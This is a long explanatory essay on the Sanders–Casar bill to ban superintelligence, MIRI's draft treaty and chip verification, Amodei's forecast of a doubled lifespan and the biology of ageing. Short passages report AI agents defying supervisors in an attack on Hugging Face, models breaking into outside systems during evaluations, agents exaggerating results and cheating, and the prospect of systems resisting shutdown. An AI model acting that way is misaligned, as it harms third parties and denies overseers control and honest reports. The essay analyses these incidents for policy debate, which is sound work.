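The pause is broader and temporary. It would apply to AI systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the section-by-section summary reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that many. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore end it early by filling the posts quickly and approving loose rules, and Congress could prolong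 it indefinitely by never funding the department.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Officials could order a dangerous system taken off the internet, modified or disabled. They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

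People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Prosecutors would have to prove only recklessness, not intent. A company could forfeit its assets and intellectual property or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means forced dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide and use export controls to hinder anyone abroad who tried to build it.

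### Match or exceed, broad or most

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from the first announcement, set a lower threshold than their later press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces. The bill uses the later definition, according to Stan's account of its text.

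| Document | Performance compared with people | Breadth | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page summary | Matches or exceeds | A broad range of domains or tasks | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Press release | Exceeds | Most domains | Could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Bill | Exceeds | Most domains or tasks | Could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |

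The summary's word "match" would have banned AGI under most definitions. Mollick already puts Claude Fable 5.2 close to AGI, so that wording might have covered the best models of 2026. The bill's own wording allows more capable models, but its limit is still much lower than Carlsmith's definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to be *far* better than any expert at basically everything. The bill would ban even fast agents that are only slightly better than humans, which Carlsmith counts as a possible substitute for superintelligence.

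A regulator would also have to decide which humans to compare a model with, since it may beat the average adult in most domains but the leading specialist in only a few. The alternative test, whether a system could disempower humanity, is even harder to apply because nobody can safely run the experiment. Officials would have to infer the answer from narrower abilities, which may be why the sponsors added the list of traits.

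### Three systems under the bill

A model that predicts protein structures, such as AlphaFold, is easy to classify because it beats people at one task and can't attempt most others. AlphaFold also needed thousands of times less computation than the threshold for the pause.

The one doubt is about weapons. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported changing their company's drug-discovery model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them. Predicting a protein's shape is much further from making a weapon, but a regulator who interpreted "help with weapons" broadly could forbid a good deal of narrow medical software.

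A general agent that designs drugs would face more legal obstacles. It would probably run on a model above the threshold, so the pause would stop work on it. It might also be permanently illegal, whether or not it beat people in most domains, because the skills it needs for biology could also let it automate AI research, the first precursor trait. It could probably design poisons too. A developer could try to comply by splitting the agent into narrow parts with a chemist in charge, much as Aguirre suggests. The ban he proposes applies only to systems that fully combine autonomy, generality and capability, whereas the bill would forbid some capabilities in any system.

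A robot controller for a lunar base would probably be legal if it only drove diggers and welded panels. But a good controller would retune itself as dust wore down the robots' joints, which is a way of modifying its own functions. Ordinary autopilots can do something similar, and the department would have to say how much change is too much. If engineers put a large general model in charge so that the robots could improvise, it would fall under the same rules as a chatbot of that size. Operating on the Moon wouldn't exempt an American company from those rules, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space.

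Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he expressed hope for medical breakthroughs. But neither the one-page summary nor the press release mentions an exemption for medicine or science. As the sponsors describe the bill, medical AI, like any other AI, would have to be small enough and have none of the forbidden traits to stay legal.

### The case for the ban, and three objections

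The sponsors argue that companies are already losing control of AI. The incidents they have in mind, listed by MeriTalk, include the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, three cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' real systems during evaluations, and one in which a Meta model hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test. Human mistakes contributed to some of these incidents, and better containment might have prevented them. But the models' conduct is harder to blame on a bad configuration. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions.

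Some people inside the industry support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that nobody should be playing such games. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, wants development to stop. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he argues that companies can't align the systems they have now, and that even if they learned to align superintelligence, a handful of people would command it and hold more power than anyone in history.

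Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that is already in use. It cites a press release in which the sponsors warn that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and can hack into computers. The bill forbids both traits. Tom's Guide counters that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both can be right, since an old or small chatbot may have none of the forbidden traits, but Reason's reading fits the bill's wording better for the leading models.

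The sponsors could accept this and defend it. In the press release, Casar says he wants to halt AI that develops new AI in place of humans. A law that took effect only at superintelligence would also come too late, because the regulator would be trying to confiscate a system that might be able to resist. The stronger complaint is that the bill sets no threshold for how much automation counts. OpenAI's agents succeed at less than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, and nobody could tell from the bill's wording whether that counts. A skinny bill would face the same problem. The current bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

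The second objection is that development would move abroad. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, expects China to ignore a ban. In his view, American companies would stop while firms like DeepSeek carried on, and the United States would lose the best tools for defending its computers. He favors enforcing existing laws against hacking and fraud instead. President Trump also sees AI as a race, and told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

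Casar replies that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address competition from China. A better reply is that the leading country can slow down without falling behind for as long as its lead lasts, and that export controls on chips can lengthen the lead. Trump says that America is ahead "by a lot". If he is right, a ban in America alone would delay superintelligence by roughly the size of that lead, and perhaps by more if rivals depend on copying American advances. It would not prevent superintelligence, so the bill's international clauses matter more than its prison terms.

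A third group worries that a ban would deprive the world of superintelligence's benefits. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that AI able to design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine against all such viruses, and that a ban would give up the vaccine to avoid the virus. Narrow tools might supply some of what people need, but probably more slowly, and some people would die waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to model this loss of life.

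### What would make a limit last

The most detailed plan for a worldwide limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Its governance researchers Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the figure in the Sanders bill. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal if developers declared them and accepted monitoring. The treaty's governing body could exempt uses it judged safe, such as medical technology. The American bill's sponsors don't mention a provision of this sort for medicine.

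To enforce the cap, members would track specialised chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep them in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. The threshold follows from the cap, because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses around 40% of that. Someone cheating with a small hidden cluster would therefore need years to reach the cap, and a large cluster is hard to hide because it needs a great deal of electricity and thousands of chips from a few suppliers.

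Inspectors would also have to know what the registered chips were doing, preferably without seeing a rival's secrets. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The owner would later give a record of the training run to inspectors, who would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of it and compare the fingerprints. An owner who had secretly trained something else could not produce a record that matched. Countries would have to agree on trusted hardware for this and make sure few chips escaped the register.

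More efficient training is a bigger threat to the limit than hidden chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would fit under the bill's threshold in a little over two years, or in about one and a half to four years across the plausible range.

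The human brain suggests that AI training could become much more efficient. Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second is probably enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. Thirty years at that speed comes to about 10^24 operations, the level at which MIRI's researchers set their ban. A cap at this level works only because known training methods are so much less efficient than a brain. Nobody knows how to close that gap, but AI that is good at AI research might find out.

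For this reason the MIRI draft would also forbid research that makes superintelligence easier to build or the treaty harder to verify, and its officials could lower the thresholds as methods improved. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan and the hardest to police, since a better algorithm can be written in a notebook. The draft relies on intelligence agencies and protected whistleblowers to catch violations, and it would let members escalate from sanctions to sabotage or force against a country that continued the banned work. The drafters thought their treaty would be enough if countries adopted it in 2025, but they conceded that technical progress could weaken it and that the political will did not exist.

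Governments could build up to a ban in stages. Representative Ro Khanna wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. A narrower Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI welcomes the bill as a source of information for later action. Any lasting ban would need such tests, though they would not restrain anyone by themselves.

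### Alignment below the line

MIRI's treaty is meant to last until people can develop superintelligence safely, so it would give researchers time to work on alignment. The Sanders bill would instead ban superintelligence permanently, and as its sponsors describe it, the ban would continue even if somebody solved alignment. Kokotajlo's worry about concentrated power is a reason to keep the ban even then. But a later Congress could repeal the law, or somebody outside its jurisdiction could build superintelligence anyway, and people would then need whatever alignment research had been done by that point.

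The bill could make alignment research harder. Many researchers hope that AI will do much of this work, which is among the "transition benefits" that Carlsmith cares about most. An AI able to do it could almost certainly automate other AI research too, so nobody could legally possess it. People would have more years to solve the problem but less help from AI. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether alignment research needs time or skilled labour more, and on whether people could trust the AI's work. Epoch AI found agents exaggerating their own results, which makes them poorly suited to a field where mistakes are hard to spot.

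Alignment would also matter for the systems that remained legal. Any fluent chatbot has the *capacity* to deceive, since it can write a convincing lie on request, so a regulator who read the ban on deception literally would have to prohibit nearly all of them. A more sensible regulator would ask whether a system deceives people without being told to. Developers would then have to show that it reliably doesn't, including when nobody can check, which is a large part of the alignment problem. The department's duty to remove the ability to subvert shutdown commands raises a similar difficulty.

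The standard can be lower than it would be for superintelligence. If a permitted drug-discovery tool cheats, chemists can catch it by repeating the experiment, and it has little power to stop them. How much alignment people need below the line therefore depends on where the line is. If the cap allows only narrow tools, people could rely mostly on testing and supervision. But if the department charters general agents just short of superhuman, those agents will need to be trustworthy in nearly all the ways a superintelligence would.

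## Amodei's forecast of a doubled human lifespan

Sanders and Casar want to outlaw the systems that Dario Amodei expects to cure most diseases. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what AI could do "if everything goes right". He predicts that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, and that people might then live to about 150. Those 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, so the forecast depends a good deal on what he means by that term.

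### What powerful AI could speed up

Amodei describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a remote worker can, such as ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work alone for weeks. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

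Even this country couldn't do everything at once. Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and what holds the work back once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five limits:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells take time to grow and animals take time to age
- missing data
- complexity, since nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
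- the laws of physics

Amodei expects intelligence to eventually find ways around every limit except the laws of physics, for example by inventing a test in a dish that replaces one in live animals.

Amodei bases his case for a tenfold speed-up on the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things. One example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, sometimes on small budgets, so Amodei concludes that the limiting factor is talent. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them all at once. At ten times the usual rate, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He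 is "very skeptical" that anyone could get a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because we know only in hindsight that this bacterial oddity was worth 25 years of attention. In 1990 a very clever AI would have faced thousands of oddities that looked equally promising, and it would have needed laboratories to find out which were useful. Better judgement would have shortened the search, but nobody knows by how much.

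### Is powerful AI short of superintelligence?

A single copy of Amodei's system could fall just short of Carlsmith's standard for superintelligence and count as one of the substitutes Carlsmith lists. But Amodei's definition sets only a minimum. In a footnote, Amodei says powerful AI will probably help build even more powerful AI. He expects this to matter less than people imagine, because the other limits would still hold progress back. Some readers objected that nobody can be sure of those limits when AI could put more thought into a problem than our whole civilisation ever has.

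The forecast therefore doesn't strictly need superintelligence, but superintelligence would probably arrive within the decade it describes. Amodei said so fairly directly in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which discusses a world with billions of intelligences "much smarter than humans at everything". Aguirre would forbid even the AI that the forecast starts with, since it combines autonomy, generality and capability. The Sanders bill would ban it on two separate grounds, because it exceeds people in most domains and because it can automate AI research.

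This makes the forecast an awkward example of a future without superintelligence, but it is still useful because the medical advances can be considered separately from the AI that Amodei imagines producing them.

### What Amodei has said since

At Davos in January 2025, Amodei said that doubling the human lifespan was "not at all crazy", according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. He reasoned that if biologists could double it in a century, and AI can fit a century of biology into 5 to 10 years, then AI could double it in that time. The argument is valid, but he gave no independent reason to think that a century of ordinary biology would be enough.

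IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that in July 2026 Amodei told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. He blamed the limits of current models, researchers' inexperience with them and the infrastructure around science. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reports that in August he said marketing campaigns promising cures would not win the public's trust.

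On 10 November Anthropic released a video for prospective shareholders. Financial Express' *Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past* quotes Amodei predicting in it that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be gone in "less than a decade". His timeline in the essay started when powerful AI arrived, but in the video it starts now. The timelines match only if powerful AI already exists or is about to. After the shares began trading on 19 November he was more careful again. Newmoney's *Καρκίνος, αλτσχάιμερ και ψυχικές νόσοι μπορούν να εξαφανιστούν σε 10 χρόνια* quotes him as saying that there are only early results and that experiments and trials will take time.

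### What AI has done in biology so far

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. For each of the five targets tried, laboratory tests found evidence that some of the designs stuck to it. UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, put the success rate at about 11%. That rate is useful because a laboratory that makes a hundred designs can expect about eleven to work.

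The result isn't a record, though. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported success rates of 9% to 88%, depending on the target, for AlphaProteo, a system that only designs proteins that bind to other proteins. OpenAI's models also had help from specialised ones. The result was notable because a general system could do this job at all, though a narrow tool may still do it better. Binding is also only the start, because a drug has to reach the right tissue, stay there long enough and do no serious harm. OpenAI similarly warned that good scores in computer tests may not make an earlier protein model of its own useful in the real world.

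Anthropic's best-known result came in September, when the company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) describes it as a possible new mechanism for editing genes. This looks like the kind of discovery that Amodei wants ten times as many of.

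But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. Either way, a human team had already found much the same thing, so the agents probably brought the discovery forward by months rather than decades. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, and finding out takes laboratory work.

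Drugs give a better test because some have reached patients. Hindustan Times' *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way* describes rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used one AI model to find a protein to target and another to suggest molecules, which human chemists then made and tested. The company had a candidate drug in 18 months, compared with the usual four and a half years. In a mid-stage trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Insilico started the project in 2019 and still needs to run a large trial.

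Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the results up to the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, well above the historical average of 40% to 65%. Of the 10 that had finished the second phase, which tests whether a drug works against the disease, 4 had succeeded, which is about average. AI therefore seems to be good at designing molecules that people can tolerate. There is little sign yet that it is better than earlier methods at choosing which proteins to target, though ten molecules are too few to be sure.

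Amodei can fairly reply that none of this tests his forecast, because these are tools and he is describing a virtual biologist that runs the whole research process. Anthropic has begun to move in that direction. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) covers partnerships with six organisations and the company's own first drug programmes, including some for rare childhood muscular dystrophies. But drugs developed by a virtual biologist would still have to go through the same trials.

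### Where the years go

Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years. The figures below are rough and exclude the nine in ten drugs entering human trials that never reach the market.

| Step | Usual time | Where AI saves time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, designing a molecule, testing it in cells and animals | 3 to 5 years | Most of it, with reports of 12 to 18 months |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, in dozens of people | 1 to 2 years | Recruitment and paperwork |
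| Phase 2: first evidence of benefit, in up to a few hundred patients | 2 to 3 years | Recruitment and choice of patients |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, in hundreds or thousands | 2 to 4 years | Recruitment, but not the wait for results |
| Review by a regulator | About 1 year | Preparing the documents |

The middle values add up to 12 years. If AI cuts the first step to 15 months and saves a year on recruitment and paperwork, a little over 8 years remain, so development becomes about one and a half times as fast. Mene Pangalos, who used to run research at the drug company AstraZeneca, is less optimistic. Waight's *Cash in as the pharmaceutical industry gets an AI boost* quotes him as saying that AI is saving "a year or two", not turning seven years into one. Even if an AI designed a perfect molecule in an afternoon, the drug would still need trials, which take nearly 7.5 years on average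 according to OpenAI.

For this reason MIT Technology Review called Amodei's ten-year timetable for cures impossible, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports. It also noted that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company spun out of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in November 2026 but has not yet begun a human trial.

AI can do more to increase the number of new drugs than to shorten the time each one takes. Mint's *AI is transforming the pharma industry for the better* cites a model in which better results in early trials alone would raise the share of candidates that succeed from 5–10% to 9–18%, so the same trials would produce almost twice as many medicines. Researchers can also test many drugs at once, which is what Amodei relies on when he says massive parallel work is possible.

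Working in parallel can only help so much when one treatment builds on another. If a round of development takes 8 years, a decade has room for only one full round, and a drug must enter development in the first two years to be finished in time. A hundred years of discoveries in ten years is therefore conceivable, but a hundred years of treatments is not, because most of the later treatments would depend on how patients responded to the earlier ones.

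Amodei answers that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. A typical cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a huge study to tell such a small effect from chance. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months because they worked so well, and he thinks a very good drug could be approved in about a year. He is right that a large effect makes trials faster. But the vaccine trials were also quick because people were catching the virus every day, so a few months were enough to see who had been protected. Alzheimer's disease and ageing develop much more slowly, so trials of treatments for them would take far longer to show results.

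### The arithmetic of living to 150

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes Amodei's main argument for a doubled lifespan, which is that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling to 150 would be "on trend".

The earlier doubling came largely from preventing child deaths. Suppose a fifth of babies die at the age of one and everyone else lives to 60. Life expectancy is then about 48. If doctors save all the babies, it rises to 60, even though adults live no longer than before. Older people gained much less. An American who reached 65 in 1900 could expect about 12 more years, compared with just under 18 in 2000. At that rate, another century would add about six years to life expectancy at 65. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that slowing ageing differs from curing diseases, but he still relies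 on the long-run trend in life expectancy.

A better test uses the mortality hazard, which is the chance of dying in a given year for someone alive at its start. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that this chance grows by a constant percentage with each year of adult life. In rich countries it now doubles about every 8 years:

hazard at age *x* = starting hazard × 2^(*x*/8)

Suppose a treatment halves the hazard at every age. A person of 80 then faces the risk that a person of 72 faces today, and everyone is in effect 8 years younger. Each further halving adds another 8 years, so

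years added = 8 × log₂(old hazard ÷ new hazard)

Curing a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age would add only 3.3 years, because three quarters of the hazard would remain. Amodei thinks that AI could cut deaths from cancer by 95% or more. If it did the same for every cause of death, the gain would be 8 × log₂ 20, or about 35 years. To add 70 years by cutting the hazard, medicine would have to cut it by a factor of 2^(70/8), or about 430. A person of 87 would then have about the same chance of dying within the year as a young teenager has now.

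Slowing the growth of the hazard works much better than cutting its level. The number of deaths at each age is the number of people still alive multiplied by the hazard they face. As a group gets older, the hazard grows by a fixed percentage each year, while the number of survivors shrinks by a percentage equal to the hazard. Deaths peak when the two percentages are equal. A hazard that doubles every 8 years grows by about 8.7% a year (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 8), so deaths peak when the hazard reaches 8.7%, at about age 87.

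If the hazard doubled only every 16 years, it would grow by 4.3% a year, and deaths would peak when it reached 4.3%. People today reach that level at 79, one doubling before the current peak in deaths at 87. At half the pace, reaching it would take twice as long, so deaths would peak at age 158.

This calculation assumes that the slowing starts at birth. For someone who starts treatment at 60, the 19 years between 60 and 79 would stretch to 38, so the most common age at death would be 98.

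| Change | Commonest age at death | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 0 |
| Cure a disease that causes a quarter of deaths | 90 | 3 |
| Halve the hazard at every age | 95 | 8 |
| Cut the hazard by 95% at every age | 122 | 35 |
| Cut the hazard 430-fold at every age | 157 | 70 |
| Halve its growth from birth | 158 | 71 |
| Halve its growth from the age of 30 | 128 | 41 |
| Halve its growth from the age of 60 | 98 | 11 |

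The formula is an approximation. It leaves out accidents, which would matter more as other deaths became rare, and demographers disagree about whether the hazard keeps growing at the same rate after about 105. But it shows that curing even nearly all diseases would not bring people to 150. A 95% cut would make 122 the most common age at death, the age at which Jeanne Calment, the longest-lived person on record, died.

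Slowing ageing would give a child most of the extra years Amodei forecasts but a 60-year-old only about a decade, which is limited life extension as defined at the start. To gain as much as a child, older people would need a treatment that reversed ageing, as the makers of the gene therapy ER-100 hope to do for cells in the eye. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at a young adult's level, the average life would last about 1,400 years, a figure Nick Bostrom uses in his model.

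Amodei's direct evidence for slowing ageing is thin. He mentions drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. The same gain in humans as in rats would extend an average life of 80 years to between 100 and 120, which is short of double. Results in rodents also don't carry over reliably to primates. Of two long experiments that fed rhesus monkeys less, one found that they lived longer and the other didn't. The turtles show that a very long life is biologically possible, but not that a drug could give one to humans.

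### How long it would take to find out

Suppose somebody has a drug for ageing and gives it to half of the people in a trial. A standard formula gives the number of deaths needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln *r*)²

Here *r* is the hazard in the treated group divided by the hazard in the untreated group. If the drug halves the hazard, *r* is 0.5 and about 65 deaths are enough. At 70, about 2% of people die each year. In a trial of 5,000 people of that age, half of them treated, about 50 untreated and 25 treated people would die in the first year, and the trial could then stop. This supports Amodei's view that large effects shorten trials.

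A drug that halves the *growth* of the hazard, the kind that could let a newborn live to 158, is much harder to detect because its effect starts at zero and builds slowly. After five years, the treated group's hazard is only about 20% lower, and it has had about 11% fewer deaths. The trial would need about 2,400 deaths, which means following more than 20,000 people for five years. Waight reports that large trials typically cost over $40,000 per patient, so this one would cost at least $800 million.

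Scientists could shorten the wait with a biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test that shows how fast somebody is ageing. Amodei considers this one of the most important things to find. Scientists would still have to show that people whose biomarker improves live longer, which takes years the first time. He accepts in another footnote that we might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years without knowing it by then.

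### Olshansky's case that radical life extension is implausible

In the same week as Amodei's essay, S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues published *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024) in *Nature Aging*. They used death records from 1990 to 2019 for Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, including Japan, Switzerland and Australia. They defined radical life extension as a gain of three years of life expectancy per decade, roughly the pace of the twentieth century.

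They found that progress had slowed since 1990. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of only six and a half years over the period, or a little over two years per decade. Deaths were also becoming concentrated in a narrower range of ages, as expected if medicine was preventing early deaths without slowing ageing. They concluded that at most about 15% of women and 5% of men in any of these populations are likely to reach 100. Even if life expectancy rose by three years per decade, adding 70 years would take more than two centuries.

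People who think lifespans will keep rising can point out that past predictions of such limits have failed. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002) that life expectancy in the leading country had risen by about two and a half years per decade since 1840, repeatedly passing the ceilings experts set for it. Newer data support Olshansky. José Andrade and colleagues (2025) applied several forecasting methods to 23 rich countries and forecast that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 would live to 100 on average. They traced more than half of the slowdown in life expectancy gains to deaths before the age of five, which are now so rare that preventing more of them would add little to life expectancy.

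Others accept the data but dispute what it implies about new medicine. Mark Hayward, who studies ageing at the University of Texas, agreed that a plateau was near but told the Associated Press that a breakthrough was always possible. The biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone then alive would reach 150.

Olshansky's team makes the same exception. Their conclusion applies "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed", and Amodei predicts that they will be. The study can't refute a forecast about treatments that nobody has invented. It does show that his argument from the trend fails, though, because the trend has been flattening for over thirty years and only something that acts on ageing itself could restore it.

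### Who would pay, and who would benefit

Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair estimated in *The economic value of targeting aging* (2021) that slowing ageing enough to add one year of life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion to Americans, and ten years $367 trillion. They based this on what people pay or give up to reduce their risk of dying, such as the extra wages from dangerous jobs, and valued healthy years more than sick ones. By their estimate, slowing ageing is worth more than curing any single disease because it postpones all of them together, whereas somebody saved from cancer at 85 may have dementia at 88.

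These sums measure how much people would value the extra years, not money that a government could spend on pensions. Amodei expects longer lives to rescue Social Security, the American state pension, because the ratio of workers to pensioners would improve. The ratio would improve only if people worked much longer. Someone who works from 22 to 65 and dies at 85 has 43 working years to pay for 20 years of retirement. If the same person lived to 150 and still retired at 65, those 43 years would have to pay for 85 years of retirement. To keep the old ratio, the retirement age would have to rise to about 109. Amodei also thinks that AI will raise productivity enough to cover much of the cost, but pensions would then depend on the AI economy and on who gets the proceeds.

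Clinical trials need people as well as money. If AI produced ten times as many good drug candidates, hospitals would need far more volunteers, nurses and doctors to test them, unless the success rate rose sharply. Pfizer hopes to double the number of drugs it gets through late-stage trials, but its chief scientific officer told MIT Technology Review that the problem "isn't solved in a day by AI".

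Amodei says that medicines, once developed, usually reach the people who need them, and that markets tend to make new technology cheap. He is less confident about poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions limit access, and says that leaving them behind would be "a terrible moral failure". His father died of hepatitis C a few years before the arrival of drugs that cure about 95% of patients, and the history of those drugs supports both his optimism and his concern. The first of them cost $84,000 per course in the United States in 2013, and some American states rationed it. Cheap copies later brought the price below $100 in some countries, but the World Health Organization reported in 2024 that only about a fifth of people with chronic hepatitis C had received the cure.

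A treatment for ageing could widen the gap in lifespan between rich and poor, which is already large. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that the richest 1% of American men live almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1%. In *New Methuselahs* (2018), the philosopher John K. Davis argues that withholding longer lives from people who can afford them would deprive them of a great deal while barely benefiting anyone else. He favours developing the treatments and subsidising them for the poor. His argument is weaker if long life brings power, because people who keep their wealth and offices for an extra 70 years leave fewer opportunities for others.

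### How much alignment the forecast assumes

The AI in Amodei's forecast would have to be aligned to a very high standard, because millions of copies would plan their own work for weeks at a time, give people instructions and run laboratories. Trials would catch most useless or harmful drugs whatever the AI's motives, but they wouldn't reveal what else the copies were doing. Current AI agents cheat far too often to be trusted to run a laboratory with that much autonomy. Amodei calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability", and his essay describes the world after somebody has dealt with that risk.

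Amodei doesn't want superintelligence to be permanently prevented. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls stopping, or even substantially slowing, AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He would deny them advanced chips for a few years and let democracies use the lead to build AI more carefully. In Carlsmith's terms, he hopes to solve or handle the alignment problem and doesn't think it can be avoided. His plan includes no other way to get the cures if alignment proves too hard.

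A more modest version of Amodei's forecast could come true without the AI he describes. Narrow models have helped to find rentosertib and design binding proteins, and people can check both kinds of result in a laboratory. Such tools can shorten the early steps of drug development but not the years of testing, and Amodei's "country of geniuses" would face largely the same limit. Stopping at narrow tools would hold medicine back most where progress needs a new idea, as it may with ageing, and would have very little effect on the next few drugs already on their way to patients.

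The people who took the drugs would keep their own values, so this forecast raises the question of shared values less sharply than most. But Amodei worries that if the same rapid progress in biology lets people increase human intelligence, the attempt could also make them less stable or more eager for power.

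## The first human trial of partial cell reprogramming

In 2026 doctors gave people a treatment meant to make old cells work like young ones for the first time. Such a treatment could do more for someone already old than slowing ageing, which would do little for them. The treatment, ER-100, comes from Life Biosciences, a small Boston company that the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair co-founded. So far each patient has had it in one eye.

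### How to make a cell younger

Nearly every cell in the body has the same DNA. A nerve cell differs from a skin cell because different genes are switched on in each. Chemical marks on and around the DNA, together called the epigenome, help maintain this difference. One of the best studied marks is the methyl group, a small cluster of atoms that attaches to DNA and often silences nearby genes.

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University showed that four proteins could reset these marks in adult mouse cells. The proteins, OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and MYC, are transcription factors, which switch genes on or off. After a few weeks of exposure to them, a small fraction of skin cells lose the marks that made them skin and become pluripotent, able to turn into any kind of cell in the body. Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2012.

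Pluripotent cells are useful in a lab dish but dangerous in a patient. A nerve cell that loses its identity stops carrying signals. It may also start multiplying as embryonic cells do and grow into a teratoma, a tumour that can contain hair, muscle and teeth.

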